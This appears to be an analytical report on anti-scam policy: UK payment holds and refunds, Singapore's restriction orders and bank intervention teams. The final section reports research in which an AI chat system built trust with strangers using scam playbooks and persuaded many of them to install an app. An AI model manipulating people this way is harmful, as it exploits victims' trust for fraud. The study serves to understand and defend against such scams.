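The Treasury doesn't know how often banks have used the power or how much fraud they have stopped with it. It said in *Payments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in June, that it discusses the policy with the regulator but does not collect data on it.

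Banks should have figures on the payments they delay, because the regulator tells them in its guidance to record the reason for each delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether the payment was eventually made. But when Frontier Economics evaluated the UK's scam policies for the Payment Systems Regulator, banks and other providers gave it no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. In interviews for the resulting report, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), one provider said it had frozen more payments than ever before. Another said it held more payments at first but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

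The only national estimates date from before the law took effect. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion by the committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, reports that the Treasury expected between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments to raise a potential fraud alert, with a best estimate of 0.12%, or 12 payments in 10,000. If fraud affects about 1 payment in 10,000, as in Ireland, at least 11 of those 12 alerts would be false alarms. A bank wouldn't hold every flagged payment, but it would have to sort through the alerts.

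The Treasury also estimated a net benefit of £87.7 million. Of this, £86.3 million was money banks would save on refunds, and the rest was the excess victims would otherwise have paid. The total leaves out the inconvenience to people whose genuine payments are late. The Treasury also had to assume how much fraud holds would prevent, so the estimate isn't evidence that they work. The committee rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak and asked for more detail on what data the government would collect, a criticism that looks fair two years later.

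### Delays in other countries

Some countries delay payments even when the bank suspects nothing. Mexico and Brazil, for example, delay the first transfer to a new payee. Such a rule can catch scams that a bank's software misses, but it also delays everyone's first payment to a new builder or landlord. It does little about later payments, which are common in romance scams. A scammer can also plan for it by getting the victim to add the payee the day before. Jones and colleagues describe these rules but don't judge how well individual measures work, because success depends so much on conditions in each country.

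Holds based on suspicion seem to be more common. In a survey for the OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds*, 59 public authorities said they had standards or requirements for providers to stop fraud the providers detect. Hong Kong's guidance suggests that banks consider pausing a payment if the customer wants to continue despite a warning. Banks there also run a 24-hour service that intercepts money after a tip from the police. In Ontario, registered financial firms can temporarily hold a withdrawal or transfer if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the account holder. The OECD doesn't report how often firms use these measures.

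### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act covers victims who insist they are not being scammed. When the government introduced the bill, The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) reported that Singapore might become the first country to give police control over such victims' bank accounts. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025).

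Under the Act, a police officer can issue a restriction order if it is necessary to protect a victim and there is reason to believe that the victim will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for them or borrow on their behalf. The text in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025) doesn't require the victim to have denied the scam. According to Fintech News Singapore, however, officers do consider whether the victim still believes the scammer and is still in contact, and they use an order only as a last resort, after trying relatives, social workers or counsellors.

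| | UK payment hold | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The sending provider | A police officer |
| What it stops | One payment | Transfers, withdrawals and new borrowing at every bank named in the order |
| Maximum length | Until the end of the fourth business day after the payment order | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days each |
| What the customer can do | Claim charges and interest caused by the delay | Apply to withdraw money, or appeal to the police commissioner |
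| Known use | The Treasury collects no data | 12 orders by 15 February 2026 |

One order can cover several banks, so it blocks some of the ways victims send money after a bank refuses a payment. A similar order in New Zealand would have stopped Vern from moving his money to a second bank or borrowing on his credit card, but he could still have paid through someone else's account.

The order also does not end the conversation with the scammer. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), which the government introduced in August, would let police order a phone company or online service to stop an account involved in a scam from contacting particular people for up to 60 days.

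Police have rarely used restriction orders. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 in the first seven and a half months. Police lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, two reached the maximum number of extensions, and nine were still in force.

The two orders that ran out suggest that a victim can stay convinced for several months. They were probably the first two issued, since an order with full extensions lasts 180 days and Fintech News Singapore reports that police had issued only two by 21 August 2025. Police can extend an order only if they think they need more time to reduce the risk, and they evidently still thought so after several months, far longer than any UK hold.

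Singapore's falling losses provide almost no evidence about the orders' effect. Victims lost S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, down from S$500.2 million a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The 12 known orders would each have had to save about S$7.5 million to explain the whole difference. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits several measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams.

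Singapore relies much more on alerting potential victims. In the first half of 2025, police and banks sent text alerts to more than 14,200 of them, which reportedly helped avert S$145 million in losses, or about S$10,000 per person alerted. The total may have the same weaknesses as NAB's totals for abandoned payments.

### Specialists who try to break the spell

Specialists phone victims to try to change their minds, so that the bank doesn't have to keep blocking payments. *Big banks are now providing emotional support to their customers* (Shorten) describes how this works at two Australian banks. NAB first sends an alert in the app or calls the customer, then passes the case to a specialist if the customer still wants to pay. About 100 of its more than 1,000 employees who work on scams are consultants trained for these conversations, and the bank has hired behavioural scientists to help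 with the wording.

At ANZ, several specialists may speak to the same victim, sometimes for hours. They help customers do their own research and work out for themselves that they are being scammed. This makes sense because victims like Ruth and Mark did check, but relied on poor evidence. A specialist can suggest a better check, such as looking up an investment firm on the regulator's register and ringing the number listed there. Evidence you have found yourself also seems harder to dismiss than a warning from a bank that the scammer has told you not to trust.

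These conversations take a lot of staff time. NAB's 100 consultants could speak to 300 customers a day if each managed three two-hour conversations. In the six months to March 2025, the bank sent about 5,500 alerts a day. The consultants could handle about 1 in 18 of these, so NAB has to choose carefully which ones to follow up.

Santander UK has a similar team, called Break the Spell. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Fraudcast* (2025) describes it as trained to interrupt scams in real time, including ones the victim doesn't yet know about.

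ANZ's head of customer protection told Shorten that "we get there eventually", but the article gives no success rate for either Australian bank, so it is hard to tell how well such teams work. A rate would also mean little unless the bank explained how it counted successes. Suppose specialists speak to 100 victims and 70 agree not to pay. Over the next three months, the scammer persuades 20 of the 70 to pay through another bank. Another 10 would have stopped without the call. The bank could truthfully report a 70% success rate, although its calls had saved only 40 people. The Australian warning letters showed that relapses are a real concern.

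The available evidence on branch staff identifies gaps in training but doesn't measure the results of training. A 2024 review of 15 banks by Australia's securities regulator, cited by the OECD, found cases where frontline staff missed signs of a scam or failed to pass them on. Only two of the six banks the regulator examined in depth had staff procedures covering all the main areas, from spotting scams to supporting vulnerable customers. Better training would probably help customers who come to the counter, but UK scam victims rarely pay in a branch.

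### Should anyone override the customer?

The main objection to holds and restriction orders is that people are entitled to make their own decisions about their money, including bad ones. An adult can lend her savings to an unreliable friend or put them into a risky investment. A bank can't always tell these choices from a scam, and if it blocks the payment, it overrides her decision.

Singapore's procedure strengthens this objection. The police can issue an order without going to court. A victim who disagrees can appeal only to the police commissioner, who can decide without a hearing and whose decision is final under the Act. The order stays in force during the appeal. It can also freeze a joint account, so a victim's husband who has never spoken to the scammer may have to ask the police for access to his own savings.

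The usual reply is that a deceived person hasn't really chosen the payment the bank is stopping. Carol wants to keep her savings safe, but Daniel has deliberately misled her into asking the bank to send them to a mule account. A bank that stops the payment is helping her do what she meant to do.

This is convincing in Carol's case, but less so when the customer has seen the evidence and rejected it. Mrs B heard her bank describe almost exactly the fraud she was caught in, and she still wanted to pay. She was wrong about the facts despite having the information. To override her, the bank must claim to understand her situation better than she does. The bank was right about Mrs B, but a bank or police officer will sometimes make the same claim to a customer who is right.

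The best approach is to match the severity of the restriction to the strength of the evidence. A bank can release a payment that it held by mistake, but it often can't recover one that has gone to a criminal, so fairly modest suspicion is enough to justify a short hold. A six-month freeze needs much stronger evidence and easy access to money for ordinary expenses. Singapore partly provides that access. Ten of the 12 people under restriction orders asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests. But people have to apply for withdrawals, because the ministry decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as a spending limit, after banks said these would require major changes to their systems.

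An independent appeal would also help. The Singapore police decide both whether to restrict an account and whether they were right to do so. UK banks may hold too many payments because they usually have to refund the victim if a payment turns out to be a scam.

### When the payment is urgent and genuine

Some genuine payments can't wait. If a bank holds Tom's £30,000 deposit for four business days, he may lose the flat. Under the UK regulations, the bank must cover any interest and late-payment charges caused by the delay, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. It doesn't have to compensate him for a lost opportunity, such as an investment he couldn't make in time, and the same reasoning seems to apply to losing the flat.

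Frontier Economics found particular concern about delays to business payments, which can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the longer holds, but they then lose some protection against fake invoices. Consumers, small charities and firms with fewer than ten employees generally can't opt out, although a late payment may hurt a small café more than a supermarket.

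The evaluation reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service has received relatively few complaints about delays. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people would complain to an ombudsman about a one-day delay. In *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected*, Which? supports longer holds but says that banks need to avoid impeding legitimate payments.

Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on four things. It is worthwhile on average if

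p × s × L > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the payment is a scam, s is the chance that the hold prevents the loss, L is the amount at stake and c is the cost to a genuine payer of waiting.

Suppose holding Carol's £9,000 payment has a 30% chance of saving the money if the payment is fraudulent, and costs her £50 in inconvenience if it is genuine. If her bank puts the risk of fraud at 1 in 200, the hold saves £13.50 on average and costs almost £50, so it isn't worthwhile. If a name mismatch raises the risk to 1 in 9, the average saving rises to £300 and the average cost falls to about £44, so the hold is worthwhile. But if delaying a genuine payment would cost her £5,000, the hold isn't worthwhile even at a 1 in 9 risk.

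Banks therefore need to know how urgent a payment really is, but they can't rely on the customer's word, because a scam victim will also say the payment is urgent and may believe it. Checking a claimed deadline quickly is safer than exempting urgent payments from holds. Tom's bank could ask him to ring his solicitor on a number he already had, and if the solicitor confirmed the account details, the payment could go out within the hour.

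## Making banks refund victims

A bank that has to refund scam victims risks its own money when it lets a suspicious payment through. Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required nearly every payment provider to refund victims. In the first year, losses to domestic scams fell by about a fifth, according to the evaluation by Frontier Economics. It is unclear how much of that fall the rule caused, and newer figures suggest that losses are rising again.

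### What the rule covers

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees when they pay a scammer through Faster Payments or CHAPS. When Carol reports the fraud, her bank must tell the student's bank within two hours. It must normally refund her within five business days, but it can take up to 35 if it needs to gather evidence. It can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It then collects half of the refund from the student's bank. If it deducts the full excess from her £9,000, each bank pays £4,450.

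The cap affects few people, because more than 99% of eligible claims are below it. It matters more for CHAPS, which carries large payments. Victims have received refunds on 86% of CHAPS claims but only 38% of the money, probably because of the cap.

Customers must also meet the consumer standard of caution, which requires Carol to consider clear warnings that a payment is likely to be a scam, report the scam promptly, answer her bank's reasonable questions about the claim and agree to a police report. She ignored a warning and gave a false reason for the payment, but her bank can refuse a refund only if she was grossly negligent. The bank can't apply the standard or the excess if she was vulnerable in a way that materially affected her ability to protect herself.

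Carol also has to report the scam within 13 months of the last payment. That is enough time for her but may be too short for victims of investment scams. Refundee, a company that helps victims claim, told Frontier that its clients took about 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Its clients may be unusually slow to report or have unusually difficult cases, and the evaluation ended too early to show how many people miss the deadline.

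The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within the same provider and payments for unlawful purposes. It also excludes civil disputes, such as a complaint about a real builder's poor work, and transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the second account. Whether a victim gets a refund can therefore depend on how the scammer routes the money. Mr and Mrs B, for example, tried to pay through an account in their own name. Under the current rule, only the payment out of that account could qualify, and only if it went to someone else's UK account and not to a cryptocurrency exchange.

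### The dispute over ignored warnings

The rule replaced a voluntary code from May 2019. Banks that signed the code agreed to refund victims, but one exception let them refuse customers who had taken too little notice of a warning. Banks and consumer groups disagreed about when a refusal was fair.

Mrs B's case illustrates the banks' side, because she still tried to pay after an employee described her situation almost exactly. Ruth's illustrates the consumer groups' side, because her caller had prepared her for the warning, so continuing after she saw it doesn't show that she was careless.

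The exception also gave banks a reason to show more warnings, whether or not they worked, because showing one could let a bank avoid a refund. Customers would then learn to tap past them.

In 2023, banks that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, and other providers refunded 17%. Even among signatories, refund rates ranged from 49% to 85% in the last figures before the new rule.

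The gross-negligence test has made it uncommon for providers to refuse claims for lack of caution. They refuse about 3% of claims by value and 4% by number on this ground, though one provider refused more than 25% and others refused none. Some providers told Frontier that the test was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Victims who lied to their bank because a scammer coached them may therefore get a refund from one bank but not from another.

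### Why liability might prevent fraud

Under the old code, the bank that sent the money generally paid the refund, so the student's bank had little financial reason to ask why his account was suddenly so busy. The table shows roughly how much each type of provider paid in refunds per £1,000 of fraud before the rule, and how much it pays per £1,000 of eligible fraud now. The earlier figures use 2023 refund rates, and the later ones use the 88% rate that the regulator reports for eligible claims.

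| Provider | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending provider that had signed the code | £680 | £440 |
| Sending provider that hadn't signed | £170 | £440 |
| Receiving provider | £0 | £440 |

All providers gained a stronger reason to stop incoming fraud, and those outside the code also gained a stronger reason to stop outgoing fraud. But for signatories, the cost of each outgoing scam fell by about a third, because the receiving provider now pays half. A signatory with as much incoming fraud as outgoing still pays more overall, so it has more reason to look for mule accounts.

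Providers' accounts broadly fit this pattern. One provider that hadn't signed the code told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls. Its chief executive had led a review, and the firm had added payment holds, better monitoring of incoming money and clearer warnings. A signatory said the rule had sped up some improvements without fundamentally changing its plans.

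Some of the improvements sound useful for someone like Carol. One signatory added an in-app indicator that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, and new rules for detecting impersonation scams. Reports of bank impersonation then fell by more than 70%. This is the bank's own before-and-after comparison, and impersonation losses were falling nationally at the time, so the new controls probably don't explain the whole drop.

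Making banks liable can't make every scam detectable. One provider described prevention of small, one-off purchase scams as "almost non-existent", because the number of alerts would overwhelm its staff and annoy honest customers. Other providers said scammers had responded to controls on large payments by asking victims for several smaller ones.

### Whether refunds make people careless

The main objection to compulsory refunds is moral hazard, the risk that people take less care because someone else bears the loss. One provider gave the example of a customer who buys expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and has little reason to check the seller if the bank will refund him within a day.

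Banks refuse few claims for lack of caution, but this is weak evidence that refunds haven't made customers less careful. Banks can refuse a claim on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent, and a customer can become much less careful without reaching that point. Banks also didn't record such refusals in the same way before the rule, so there is no earlier rate to compare. The share has not risen since the rule began. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that it was about 2% of claims in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 3% over the first 18 months.

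Low awareness is somewhat better evidence, since people can't rely on a rule they haven't heard of. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) surveyed consumers in January 2025 and found that only 24% knew about the policy. Among victims, 49% hadn't tried to get a refund, most often because they didn't know they could recover the money or thought it was impossible.

But customers can expect a refund without knowing the law. Gemma went ahead with a suspicious transfer because her bank had refunded her before. In the January survey, 53% of people who had already received a refund were confident of getting one in future, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. Repeat claims have also increased, but the increase began before the rule, and Frontier found no sign that it has accelerated. In an earlier survey by the Payment Systems Regulator, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant,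 but self-reported vigilance doesn't show how carefully people make payments.

If moral hazard exists, it should be easiest to find in purchase scams, where a few checks might prevent the loss. The number of payments in these scams has risen by more than 10% since the rule began, but that could equally reflect less careful buyers or more fraudulent adverts. Many purchase scams cost less than £200, so a £100 excess leaves those victims with at least half of the loss. Providers outside the old code applied an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for signatories. If a provider introduced or dropped the excess, researchers could test for moral hazard by checking whether purchase scams among its customers changed more than those at other providers.

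Customers might also invent scams to get refunds. Providers rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but all of the increase came from medium and large providers that hadn't signed the code. The evidence so far doesn't show that refunds have made customers generally careless, but it is too indirect to rule out an effect on small purchases.

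### The fall in the first year

For its evaluation, Frontier collected data from 23 providers that handle about 95% of Faster Payments, surveyed firms and held 25 interviews. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, not when they complained. To compare recent months fairly with earlier ones, it counted only losses victims reported within six months, which make up about 80% of the 2023 total.

It then fitted this model to 30 months of data:

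monthly losses = a + (b × transition) + (c × after) + summer effects + error

"Transition" is 1 from January to September 2024, when providers were preparing for the rule, and 0 otherwise. "After" is 1 from October 2024. The baseline, a, is therefore the average for April to December 2023, adjusted for the peak in losses each summer. The main result, c, is the difference between the baseline and the first year of the rule. It was −£6.1 million a month (−21%), or −£73 million a year.

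That difference is fairly robust. If the transition is assumed to start three months earlier or later, the fall is between £5.5 million and £7 million a month. Without the summer adjustment, it is about £7.7 million. Losses also fell relative to the growing value of Faster Payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

The number of scam payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Most of the rebound came from small purchase scams, and some may have come from scammers splitting large payments.

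### How much of the fall the rule caused

The model shows that losses were lower after October 2024, but it does not show why. The rule applied to every provider at once, so there was no control group of similar firms without it. Attributing the whole £73 million to the rule assumes that losses would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level.

Frontier argues that fraud losses would probably have grown without the rule, because people make more online payments and criminals have better AI tools. If so, the rule prevented more fraud than the estimate suggests. But total APP losses had already fallen by 17% in 2022 and 5% in 2023, according to UK Finance. If that decline would have continued anyway, the estimate is too high. Nine months of data from before the transition are too few to establish a trend.

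Longer payment holds and the last compulsory name checks started at about the same time, in October 2024. Frontier points out that name checks already covered about 90% of payments. But the remaining providers received a disproportionate share of fraud, so checks there could have had an outsized effect.

Its best evidence for the rule is that the providers with the highest fraud rates in 2023, which had the most to lose from the new liability, improved the most.

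| Change in fraud as a share of payments | Five highest rates in 2023 | Five lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming fraud | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or didn't fall |
| Outgoing fraud | Fell by 43% to 88% | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a provider's fraud rate in 2023 was four times the average, partly because a gang had found a gap in its checks. If half of the excess was temporary, the rate would fall to 2.5 times the average the next year, a drop of 38%, even without a change in the law. With regression to the mean, some of the best performers would also get worse, as happened with outgoing fraud.

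It is a less convincing explanation for incoming fraud. Before the rule, the worst providers received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best. Gaps that large probably reflect lasting differences in how firms vet and monitor accounts, and falls of up to 94% are hard to attribute to luck. Incoming fraud is also where the rule changed every provider's incentives. But the worst providers had the most room to improve, so other changes, including name checks and pressure from regulators, could also have reduced their fraud the most.

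Analysts could help separate the explanations by ranking providers on their fraud rates from April to July 2023, then measuring later changes against a baseline of August to December 2023. A firm that ranked badly only because of bad luck in the first period would have mostly recovered before the comparison began.

The rule probably caused part of the fall, because the largest improvements came where its incentives were strongest and firms said it had influenced their spending. How much of the fall it caused is unknown. Frontier concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially". The Payment Systems Regulator went further when it announced the results, saying that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy".

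### Why UK Finance reports a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described this as the sharpest increase since the pandemic-era boom in scams. The two results can both be right because their sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim.

Suppose Anil paid £15,000 for his fake bonds in March 2024, discovered the fraud in September 2025 and got his bank's decision a month later. UK Finance would include the £15,000 in its losses for 2025, although he paid before the rule existed. Frontier would date the payment to March 2024 and leave it out of its main comparison because he took more than six months to report it.

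UK Finance's figure for consumers' domestic Faster Payments rose by 20%, so its wider scope, which includes larger businesses and international payments, isn't the main reason for the difference.

Slow reporting of investment scams explains only part of the rise. When Frontier removed investment scams from UK Finance's data, losses in the second half of 2025 were still 21% higher than in the second half of 2023. Frontier's own data, sorted by claim date, showed a similar rise. This similarity is reassuring about the quality of the data, but it doesn't fully explain why claims rose by a fifth while scams fell by a fifth. The busy summer of 2025 may have affected the half-year comparison, and victims of romance scams can also take a long time to report.

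Victims may also have begun to report scams more slowly. The six-month cut-off gives a fair comparison only if the share of losses reported within six months stays the same. If that share fell from 80% to 70%, measured losses would fall by 12.5% even if total losses hadn't changed. It would have to fall from 80% to about 63% to produce the whole 21% drop. A smaller shift is plausible, because victims take longer to report investment scams, which may have become a larger share of losses.

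The latest figures are less encouraging. UK Finance recorded £316 million of APP losses in the first half of 2026, up from £257.5 million in the first half of 2025. The number of cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter. About 69% were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods don't arrive, so slow reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Advance fee cases more than doubled, and their losses rose 73% to £34 million. Investment scams cost the most, at £126.3 million, and some of those payments will date from before the rule.

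Refunds under the rule also rose, from about £60 million in the third quarter of 2025 to £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the policy began. Some growth was inevitable, because the rule covers only payments made since October 2024 and victims of slower scams are still coming forward. The regulator would need to repeat Frontier's analysis on scams after September 2025 to find out whether the first-year fall lasted.

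### Why there are several refund rates

Banks refund 61%, 65%, 88% or 97% of losses, depending on who is counting. Most of the difference comes from which losses they include.

| Refund rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | Share of all APP losses in 2025, including business and international payments | UK Finance |
| 65% | Share of confirmed Faster Payments scam losses from January to September 2025, including many that the rule excludes | Frontier Economics |
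| 88% | Share of losses in claims that banks judged eligible, October 2024 to March 2026 | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 97% | "In-scope" claims, with no calculation given in the announcement | Payment Systems Regulator |

The first figure comes from UK Finance (2026), which reports that banks returned £354.3 million in 2025. If the 65% and 88% rates described the same scams, about £74 of every £100 lost would be eligible for a refund, and victims would get £65 back. The 88% rate is below 100% partly because the total it is based on includes the excess and any loss above the cap.

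The unexplained 97% is easy to confuse with the Payment Systems Regulator's October 2025 report that providers had resolved 97% of claims within 35 days. Resolved claims can include ones that providers rejected.

The lower rates better indicate a victim's chance of getting money back, while the 88% is the share that banks refund on claims they accept. None of the rates includes unreported losses. The share of confirmed losses refunded also ranges from 21% to 94% across providers, partly because they keep records differently and some had more customers who fell for excluded scams.

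It is also unclear how much the rule has raised refunds. Frontier's like-for-like measure shows the refund rate rising from 54% to 65%, but UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show banks returning 68% of losses in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. The two sources treat cryptocurrency scams, recovered money and transfers within the same bank differently. Refund rates rose most at providers outside the old code, from an average of 16% to 35%.

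### Where the fraud may have gone

If the rule makes ordinary bank transfers harder to exploit, scammers may switch to payments it doesn't cover. Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), cited by Frontier, studied 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums and found that criminals discussed ways around anti-fraud technology more often after firms introduced it. Several types of fraud that the rule doesn't cover have grown since 2023.

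| UK losses | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International APP scams, personal accounts | £21 million | £60 million |
| APP payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | About £59 million | About £153 million |
| Card fraud | £551 million | £595 million |
| Unauthorised remote banking fraud | £152 million | £104 million |

International payments seem the most likely place for scams to have moved. Losses on them were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose sharply as UK providers tightened their checks on incoming money. A scammer who can no longer keep a UK mule account open can ask victims to send the money abroad. The timing is consistent with this shift, but it doesn't show how many of these scams would otherwise have used a UK account.

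The cryptocurrency figures are harder to interpret. Frontier estimated them using data from 13 providers that handle a little over half of Faster Payments. Losses were already growing in mid-2023, grew faster while firms prepared for the rule, and fell slightly after it began. Many of these payments are also in Frontier's main data, so its 21% result includes most of the increase.

Card fraud losses offer little evidence that the rule pushed criminals into other kinds of fraud. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) puts losses at £592.5 million in 2024, so almost all of the increase came before 2025, the rule's first full year. Criminals could have switched to card fraud early, while banks were preparing for the rule, but total unauthorised fraud barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

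The rise in APP scams between accounts at the same provider, which the rule doesn't cover, is more suspicious. Cases rose from under 2,000 in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025. Most involved small sums, and there are still few of them compared with the about 480,000 cases on Faster Payments.

### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Frontier estimates that the policy costs providers an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention and the rest for handling claims and reporting. This figure excludes refunds, which move a loss from the victim to the banks without changing its size. Total refunds barely changed, because higher refund rates offset lower fraud. Subtracting the costs from the £73 million fall in losses gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

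This result depends on how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule breaks even at the lower cost if it caused 60% of the fall, and at the higher cost if it caused 77%. Some of the spending would probably have happened anyway, which would lower both thresholds.

In a broader calculation, Frontier adds £18 million for scams that victims haven't yet reported, assuming these fell as much as the others. It then subtracts £39 million, assuming the rule caused the entire rise in international scams. The resulting net benefit is between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule, but this is a judgement.

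Neither result includes the cost of delays to honest customers, which the regulator had put at £6 million to £25 million a year before the rule began. Subtracting that from the main estimate would leave anything from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million. Frontier also leaves out the value of preventing distress. It estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year, and in the regulator's survey 85% of victims reported lasting effects. Adding a modest value for each avoided scam, such as £500, would raise the benefit by £17 million, enough to turn even the £8 million loss into a gain.

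### How other countries divide the loss

No other country in this comparison has a refund duty as broad as the UK's. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks or phone companies compensate some phishing victims if the company breached specific duties, such as sending transaction alerts. It covers payments that a criminal makes with stolen login details, so it wouldn't help Carol, who sent the money herself.

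Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, gives banks, phone companies and online platforms duties to prevent and disrupt scams. Companies that breach these duties can face large fines, and victims can seek compensation from them. But a victim has no automatic right to a refund if every company met its duties.

EU law generally requires refunds for unauthorised payments but not for payments that a scammer persuaded the customer to make. In November 2025, negotiators agreed on rules that would require a bank to refund customers who paid a criminal posing as that bank. Platforms that failed to remove fraudulent content after someone reported it would also owe money to banks. These rules would cover Carol but not Anil, whose scammers posed as an investment firm.

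US federal law has a similar gap. It limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but it doesn't normally require a bank to refund a transfer the customer made because of a scam. Since 2023, banks on the payment network Zelle have refunded some victims of impostors under the network's own rules.

| | Who bears the loss when a victim sends the money | Recent trend in reported losses |
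|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving providers, for eligible claims | APP scams up 22% in the first half of 2026 |
| Singapore | Usually the victim | All scams down 18% in the first half of 2026 |
| Australia | The victim, unless a company failed in its duties | All scams down 26% in 2024 |
| EU | Usually the victim, until the new rules apply | All payment fraud up from about €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 |
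| US | Usually the victim | All consumer fraud up 25% in 2024 |

These trends don't show which system works best, because the totals cover different crimes and years. But Australia's losses fell by a quarter before its new law passed and without a UK-style refund rule, so British losses might also have fallen without one.

The Australian and European approaches also put pressure on the companies whose services scammers use to find victims. Business Quarter reports that 58% of UK cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks. Each channel accounted for a third of the losses, but the UK rule does not require online platforms or phone companies to contribute to refunds.

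## Experiments with AI as the scammer

Researchers can't let an AI steal people's savings, so they have tested separate parts of a scam. In experiments, AI systems have befriended strangers by text, obtained made-up passwords over the phone and collected delivery fees from simulated buyers. They did well at all three, but no human participant risked any money or saw a bank's warning. Criminals use AI too, but in most documented cases, people used it to write and translate messages rather than letting it run the scam.

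### What scam workers say about AI

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which someone befriends a victim online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of the workers, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them forced into the job by traffickers. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

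Low-level scam workers message large numbers of strangers, drop those who seem poor or sceptical, and spend weeks building trust with the rest. They then hand each victim to a senior colleague, who gets them to pay. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the low-level work. The researchers think AI could readily take over this work because it consists of repetitive text conversations that follow a playbook. The 87% figure may not hold for other operations, and it doesn't measure how much of the work AI already does.

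The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described early trials of automation, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than automation.

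They also said that only the most skilled people handle the payment stage, and Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue. If it does, an AI might spend weeks winning a victim's trust, but a human would still coach the victim when the bank called.

### A week of chatting with an AI

The researchers also tested whether an AI could build that trust. They told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was actually an AI system running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models much weaker than today's. The other was a university recruit with six hours of training. Both followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

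On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 10 (46%) did what the AI asked and 4 (18%) did what the human asked. The researchers couldn't ethically ask for money, and they chose an app because real scammers get victims to install fake investment platforms. But the app was free and easy to delete, and Gressel and colleagues say the 46% doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

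The percentages are very imprecise because there were only 22 participants. The plausible range is about 27% to 65% for the AI and about 7% to 39% for the human. The probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large depends on how many participants installed both apps. It is about 3% if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% if none of them did.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may have preferred the second app itself. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out. The researchers say they left for unrelated reasons, but those who stayed may have enjoyed the chats more than those who left. The human partners the AI beat were also briefly trained amateurs. Unlike professional scammers, they had neither months of practice nor a gang threatening them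 if they missed a quota.

The questionnaires give somewhat stronger evidence that people liked and trusted the AI. Participants rated it higher for overall trust, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". Part of its advantage may have come from replying within minutes and getting back in touch after a silence, but that would help it in a real scam too.

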